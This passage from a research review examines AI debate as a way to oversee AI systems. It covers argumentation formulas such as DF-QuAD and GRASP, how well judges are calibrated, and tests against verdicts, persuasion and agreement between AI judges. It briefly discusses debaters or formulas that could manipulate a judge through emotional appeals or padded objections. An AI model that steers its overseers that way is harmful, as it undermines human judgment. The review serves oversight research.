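The separate arguments for "too high" and "too low" show the direction of a disagreement, whereas an ordinary attack on the claim "there is a 75% chance" would show only that someone disagrees.

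The program uses an adapted version of DF-QuAD to check whether a participant's forecast is consistent with their votes. Someone who gave a high rating to the case for a lower probability, dismissed the case for a higher one and then forecast 90% would contradict themselves. The degree that DF-QuAD computes is never used as the forecast, which remains a person's estimate of how likely the event is.

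Irwin and colleagues report that their experiment suggests a potential gain in forecasting accuracy. But the check tests only for consistency, so a participant who votes consistently can still forecast badly. The check might also block a good forecast that rests on knowledge the participant never put into the graph.

The design would carry over to AI debate fairly easily. The debaters could argue over whether an 80% chance of a safe release is too high or too low, and the judge would state a probability at the end. The program could flag any conflict between that probability and the judge's ratings of the arguments, but would not replace the judge's estimate.

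### How accurate and how confident human judges are

The judge's final confidence needs checking too, and debate experiments have measured it. Their judges read transcripts and saw no computed labels or degrees, so the results show how people judge without them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

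After each round, the judges stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule rewards honest probabilities and heavily penalizes overconfidence. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% instead of 99% loses only about 0.14 points. A judge who favors the wrong answer scores −3.32 at 90% confidence and −6.64 at 99%.

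The judges also had help with calibration. The screen showed the score they would get if each answer were correct, and they learned the right answer after every debate. They were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they gave high probabilities. In a third of their mistakes, they had stopped the debate after one round or right after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their latest reasoning.

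*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

In their own October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading one debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

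Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% with debate, while in consultancy it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate figures are consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 judges answering correctly. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than a coin toss. The gap between this result and the 84% in the earlier study is hard to interpret because the questions, debaters and their access to evidence all differed.

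More confident judges were right more often. For this analysis, the researchers combined the judges from the debate and group deliberation experiments:

| Verdicts included | Share that were correct |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of 75 or more | 74.0% |
| Confidence of 85 or more | 75.0% |

Only 27.6% of the verdicts had a confidence of 85 or more, and the figures imply that about 56% of the others were correct. Confidence therefore helps identify the more reliable verdicts but overstates their reliability. If these judges meant their ratings as probabilities, at least 85% of the most confident verdicts should have been correct. A developer could treat such ratings like degrees and remap them, in this case to 75%.

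Confidence was less useful for combining verdicts. When the researchers grouped judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.06% before the debate to 62.50% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, it rose from 45.83% to 65.28%. Weighting added only about 2.8 percentage points both before and after the debate, so the gain from the debate was the same.

AI judges can't replace people in such measurements. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

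AI judges can be overconfident too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4 Turbo gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them directly. They trained it on human verdicts from earlier debates, then read its confidence from the probability it assigned to each debater's name instead of the figure it wrote down, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. Calibration mattered because the judge's confidence was the reward used to train the debaters, so errors in it would have affected what they learned.

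A judge can also use these accuracy figures to estimate how much weight to give a computed label. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time, a label is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, the judge's answer is correct about 89% of the time. When they disagree, it is still correct about 78% of the time, so the judge should keep the verdict but be less confident in it. For a judge who is right only 57.6% of the time, the same label would be slightly more reliable than their own verdict. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, because a misleading argument could both fool the judge and distort the graph.

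## Tests against recorded verdicts and opinion change

A developer who wants to know whether a computed result is accurate has to compare it with something. Researchers have used four main targets. For the code change, each would ask a different question:

| Target | Question about the code change |
|---|---|
| Truth | Was the change safe? |
| Official verdict | Did the release board approve it? |
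| Persuasion | Did the debate change anyone's opinion of it? |
| Agreement | Do two AI judges rank the arguments about it in the same order? |

A board can approve an unsafe change, and two AI judges can agree on a bad ranking, so matching a verdict or another judge does not show that an answer is correct. In these tests, a formula or an AI model predicted people's verdicts, votes and opinions. Those people never saw an accept/reject label or a graded score.

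### Six sets of debates

The broadest test is in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, which divides methods of this kind into four stages:

1. **Construction.** A model writes or extracts arguments and decides how they are related.
2. **Assessment.** A model or a fixed rule supplies base scores, weights for the arrows, or preferences between arguments.
3. **Formal reasoning.** A semantics computes degrees or labels.
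4. **Decision.** A threshold turns the result into an answer, or a language model reads the result and decides.

In the paper's graded method, Qnt-Arg, AI agents write arguments for the original speakers. A language model scores the arguments and the arrows. The root claim's base score comes from a second AI model, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. DF-QuAD then computes the root claim's degree, and the answer is "true" if the degree is at least 0.5.

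The researchers tested it on 2,186 claims about the outcomes of real debates, after removing the announced results from the transcripts. In the table, "direct prediction" is the second model's answer without a graph, so the last column shows what the graph added. Most of the claim counts follow from the percentages.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Claims | Direct prediction | Graded method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
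| CMV | whether a reply changed the original poster's view | 498 | 70.28% | 70.88% |
| IQ2 | whether the "for" side gained more audience support | 105 | 60.00% | 60.00% |
| DebateArt | whether the "pro" side won | 94 | 77.66% | 76.60% |
| CEDAR | whether the affirmative side won | 489 | 66.46% | 67.89% |
| Supreme Court | whether the petitioner won | 500 | 76.60% | 81.00% |
| Wikipedia | what editors decided to do with a page | 500 | 97.80% | 97.80% |
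| All | | 2,186 | 76.99% | 78.41% |

The graph added 31 correct answers, 22 of them on Supreme Court cases. Across the Supreme Court cases, asking a language model five times without a graph and taking the most common answer scored higher than using the graph, at 83.60%. On CMV and IQ2, the two datasets that record persuasion, the graph added three correct answers out of 603.

The graph helped when the direct prediction was uncertain. When that prediction's confidence was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, so it must have added a net 39 correct answers on the remaining claims.

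One IQ2 debate was about whether competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs. The "for" side gained 19 points of audience support and the "against" side lost 4, but the direct prediction gave the "for" side only a 0.385 chance of the larger gain. Two replies in the graph were that the opponents' emotional anecdotes might not win over undecided voters. Including the weight of those replies raises the root claim's degree from 0.492 to 0.526, which changes the answer to "true". The replies were good reasons to expect audience opinion to shift, but they had little to do with whether sports should accept the drugs.

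The 78.41% figure pools court rulings, editors' decisions, debate wins and changes of mind. None of the six datasets records whether a claim about the world is true.

### An uneven comparison of labels and degrees

The researchers also applied their label method, Qlt-Arg, to the same generated arguments, along with several simpler ways of deciding:

| Method | What made the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
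| Graded method | DF-QuAD and a threshold | 78.41% |
| Grounded labels and credibility scores | language model | 75.39% |
| Graph and scores, with no computed result | language model | 75.07% |
| Text of the arguments | language model | 73.92% |
| Each agent's first argument, for or against | majority vote | 71.82% |

The graded method's three-point lead over the label method may not be due to the use of degrees, because the methods also differed in how they produced an answer. In the graded method the degree decided the answer, while in the label method a language model received the labels as advice and could ignore them.

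The methods also received different information. The graded method started from a prediction that was already right 76.99% of the time. When the researchers took the starting score from the language model instead, the graded method's accuracy fell to 75.30%, almost the same as the label method's. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from the better starting score.

Comparing DF-QuAD, the graded method, with the language model that read the graph is fairer, because both had the same arguments, scores, arrow weights and starting score. DF-QuAD was 3.34 percentage points more accurate. The language model would have done better by repeating the starting score than by weighing it against the graph. This suggests that a fixed formula can combine such numbers better than a language model does. It doesn't show how the language model would have used a computed degree, because the model was never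 given one.

A clean test would give one judge the same debates with labels, with degrees and with neither.

### Retrieved evidence and true answers

The same paper's fact-checking tests do have truth as their target. With ten retrieved passages per question, the results were:

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
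| Direct prediction from the passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| Graded method | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |
| Labels for every question | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Labels only if they exclude a passage | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

Labels did better than degrees on the first two datasets. On DeepFact-Bench, they did worse when used for every question and tied when used selectively, and direct prediction beat both.

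The labels could not have contributed much to this, because the grounded extension accepted every passage for 73% to 94% of the questions. On DeepFact-Bench, the selective version used labels for only about 13 of about 200 claims and gave the language model's ordinary answer for the rest.

The problem is clearer on CONFACT, where labels did best. Judging by the percentages, the language model answered 478 of 611 questions correctly from the passages alone. Adding labels and credibility scores only where the labels excluded a passage raised this to 479, while adding them everywhere raised it to about 490. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from questions for which every passage had the same label. The credibility scores may have helped there, or telling the model that no passage had defeated another may have helped.

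The paper reports a larger gain of 8.54 percentage points on questions where the labels excluded something. But that gain is relative to a different AI model's direct prediction, not to the language model that used the labels.

### Juries and online crowds

Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes (2022), in *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks*, determined the winner of a debate from labels alone. They used 29 debates from a Catalan university tournament, each scored by a jury. For each debate, they used a program to compute the preferred extensions and picked the side with more accepted arguments as the winner. They also tried naive extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments with no internal conflict, even if attacks from outside go unanswered.

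Counting accepted arguments did no better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.53 for preferred extensions and 0.48 for naive ones, compared with 0.55 for random answers. This is unsurprising because a side with one decisive argument and a side with ten minor ones can both have all their arguments accepted. The jury also considered qualities that an attack graph leaves out, such as fluency.

The best result, 0.64, came from a neural network given the text of the arguments in each naive extension. The same network reached only 0.52 with preferred extensions. Naive extensions may have done better because there were more of them. The 29 debates produced 471 naive extensions but only 32 preferred ones, and the network treated each extension as a separate example. Each test had only six debates, so the scores are very uncertain even though they are averaged over three runs.

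In *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation*, Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues used degrees to predict the verdicts of a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The root claim is that the poster did nothing wrong, and the post supports it. A language model labels each comment as attacking or supporting the post or comment it answers. The program predicts "not in the wrong" if the root claim's degree is above 0.5.

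The researchers collected 823 threads and kept 165 for testing. They compared four gradual semantics, with base scores that were either equal or higher for comments with more upvotes:

| Semantics | F1, equal base scores | F1, base scores from upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.807 | 0.816 |
| QuAD | 0.749 | 0.805 |
| Euler-based, with powers of 2 | 0.737 | 0.826 |

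A program that always answered "not in the wrong" would score about 0.65, so the graphs contain useful information. With suitable base scores, the choice of formula made little difference.

However, the forum's verdict is the one given in the comment with the most upvotes, so the second set of base scores gives the most weight to the comment that determines the answer. Equal base scores avoid this, but the comment is still in the graph, and a program that read only that comment would be right every time. The test shows that a degree can summarise the opinion of a crowd whose votes are already known, but judges of an AI debate have no such votes to summarise. Matching the crowd's verdict also does not establish whether the posters had behaved badly.

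### Formulas fitted to opinion change

In the studies so far, researchers chose a formula and then tested it. *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, by Pireaud, David and colleagues, instead fits the formula to data. Its 600 debates come from an earlier experiment on GPT-4's persuasiveness, in which each debater was either a person or GPT-4. The human debaters rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

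A language model split each transcript into statements, an average of 27 per debate, and labelled the attacks and supports between them. It also rated each statement on ten attributes, such as clarity and emotional appeal, and each attack or support on seven. The root claim's base score was the participant's rating before the debate, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The root claim's degree was the predicted rating after the debate.

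The program learned how much each attribute should count and how to combine the arguments. In one version, it multiplied total support and total attack by separate learned weights, so the data, rather than a designer's prior choice, determined whether attacks counted for more than supports.

The researchers kept 90 debates for testing and set three tasks. The program had to predict whether the participant moved between being against, neutral and in favour; whether agreement rose, fell or stayed the same; and by how many points it changed.

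| Method | Stance changed | Direction | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 61.1% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Two human experts, on 25 debates | 62.0% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Best language model | 64.4% | 47.8% | 32.2% |
| Graph neural network | 66.7% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Best fixed formula | 64.4% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Best fitted formula | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% |

The fitted formula was best at predicting whether a stance changed, but the neural network was better at predicting the direction of the change. A judge would probably care more about direction, because it shows which side the debate helped.

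Even the 72.2% is weak evidence. It represents 65 correct answers out of 90, compared with 55 for always giving the most common answer, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.064). It is also the best result from hundreds of combinations of functions, so some of the advantage is probably luck. When Pireaud and colleagues retrained the formula that scored 72.2% from ten random starting points, its average accuracy was 65.0%. A fixed formula that used only one attribute of each statement and one of each arrow reached 71.1%, though this was also the best result of many.

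The data are also noisy. In more than a third of the cases, the participant's assigned side did not match their own opinion. The language model's attacks and supports agreed only moderately with those of experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Opinion change may be hard to predict from a transcript, since the two human experts did better than always guessing the most common answer on only one of the three tasks, and by less than a percentage point.

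A better fit would not necessarily make the formula suitable for AI debate. If emotional appeals changed people's minds, a formula fitted to these data would give weight to such appeals. That would be correct for forecasting opinion but harmful in a tool meant to protect a judge from manipulation.

### Agreement between AI judges

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely six AI judges agreed when ranking the same arguments. It used 300 debates written by language models, with 20 or 40 arguments each. When judges read a whole debate and ranked its arguments, their average agreement on Kendall's tau was 0.34 for independently written arguments and 0.31 for turn-by-turn debates. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At 0.34, two judges put about a third of all pairs of arguments in opposite orders.

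GRASP gives each judge a smaller task. The judge scores how strongly one argument attacks another, from 0 to 1, for every ordered pair. A program then computes each argument's strength:

strength(x) = (1 + 0.6 × defence of x) / (1 + attack on x)

The attack on x is the sum of its attackers' strengths, each multiplied by its attack score. An argument defends x if it attacks one of x's attackers. A defender contributes its own strength multiplied by the scores of two attacks, its own on the attacker and the attacker's on x. The program repeats the calculation until the strengths settle, then ranks the arguments. Agreement rose to about 0.62 in both kinds of debate, so judges disagreed about the order of 19% of pairs, down from a third.

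Giving the judges a definition of what GRASP measures did not have this effect. Misra and colleagues told them it was how well the attacks on each argument are answered in the debate. Agreement was then 0.39 for independent arguments and 0.06 for turn-by-turn debates.

The improvement may owe little to how the formula treats defence. GRASP ranks arguments in nearly the reverse order of their total incoming attack, with a rank correlation of about −0.96. In a variant that rescales the attack scores, the correlation is between −0.998 and −1.000, and agreement is still about 0.60. Adding up each judge's attack scores would therefore produce nearly the same agreement. Summing 19 or 39 separate scores also averages out many small errors, which a single overall ranking cannot do.

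Under GRASP's formula, a defender can strengthen a claim by raising weak objections to it and answering them. In the dispute about the load test, with every attack score at 1, the reply b gets a strength of 1, the objection a gets 0.5, and the root claim c gets 1.6 / 1.5 = 1.07. Without the objection, c would get only 1, and with ten answered objections it gets 7 / 6 = 1.17. The h-categorizer has the opposite weakness, since an opponent can lower a claim's strength by padding the debate with failed objections.

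Misra and colleagues also checked whether the strengths reflect what people find convincing. They used online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side, and kept 5,717 for the final test. The side with the greater total strength won 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between the difference in strength and the vote margin was −0.009. In this test, a smaller and older language model supplied the attack scores instead of the AI judges, by estimating how likely two texts were to contradict each other. Poor attack scores could therefore explain some of the failure. Simpler formulas did about as badly, at 51%.

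Misra and colleagues designed GRASP to measure how well an argument stands up within the graph, and they explicitly exclude truth and persuasion. They therefore do not regard the result as a failure.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* instead measures how closely AI judges' rankings of arguments match those of a formula, QuAD. Four language models from 2024 ranked the arguments in plain dialogues. On short debates, the average rank correlation with QuAD was 0.11 when the researchers asked only for a ranking, and 0.46 when they also gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. On the longer debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the highest average was 0.35.

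Newer models may follow QuAD more closely, but it is unclear whether they should. QuAD can count the same evidence in favour of a weak claim and against a strong one. Every argument also had the same base score, so a model could lose points for ranking a badly reasoned argument lower.

### Which arguments to read first

A judge may not have time to read a whole debate. In *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) studied how much reading order matters, using 2,959 debates from Kialo, a website where users attach supporting and opposing arguments to a claim. They simulated readers who stop partway and compared the degrees in the part read with those in the full graph. They compared only the degrees of the root claim and the arguments directly attached to it.

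The best reading order covered all the arguments at one level before the replies below, alternating between the two sides and starting with the highest-rated arguments. Readers who followed it reached the correct ranking after reading 17% to 50% of the debate, depending on the semantics and the measure of error. Reading arguments in the order they were posted did badly. The first arguments often come from the person who started the debate and tend to favour the root claim.

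An earlier study of Kialo debates, which used grounded semantics, recommended following each line of argument to its end before starting the next. Thieyre and colleagues get a similar result when they give every argument equal importance. The difference therefore seems to depend mainly on which arguments the reader cares about, rather than on whether the method uses labels or degrees.

Labels and degrees do behave differently partway through a debate. Suppose a judge reads the code change one level at a time, starting with c, a and d, then b, then e:

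| Arguments read | Grounded label of c | DF-QuAD degree of c, base scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, d | rejected | 0.125 |
| c, a, d, b | rejected | 0.188 |
| all five | undecided | 0.250 |

The degree approaches its final value in steps, while the label stays the same until the last argument changes it. A tool that showed grounded labels during a debate would need to warn the judge that unread replies could still reverse them.

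The study's target is the result computed from the full graph, so if that result is wrong, the best reading order leads the judge to the wrong answer sooner. The simulation also assumes that readers weigh arguments as the formula does, but experiments with people give little reason to expect this.

### From one target to another

Agreement between AI judges is the easiest target to reach without learning anything about how strong the arguments are, since six judges that sorted arguments alphabetically would agree perfectly. A ranking that changes with the choice of AI judge can't be reliable, so high agreement is still useful, but it rules out only that kind of error.

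A formula that predicts people's opinions well also reproduces the effects of whatever misled them. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judges' verdicts shifted when the experimenters manipulated style. A formula that predicted those verdicts perfectly would have shifted by the same amount.

Official verdicts depend on procedural rules as well as the facts. A court may acquit a guilty defendant because the police obtained the evidence illegally, so a formula that correctly rated the defendant as guilty would mispredict the verdict.

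Suppose a formula predicts a judge's verdict 78% of the time, and the judge is right 60% of the time. The formula's own accuracy could be as low as 38% (60% − 22%), if it disagrees with the judge only when the judge is right, or as high as 82% (60% + 22%), if it disagrees only when the judge is wrong. A developer can tell these cases apart only by testing the formula on questions with known answers.
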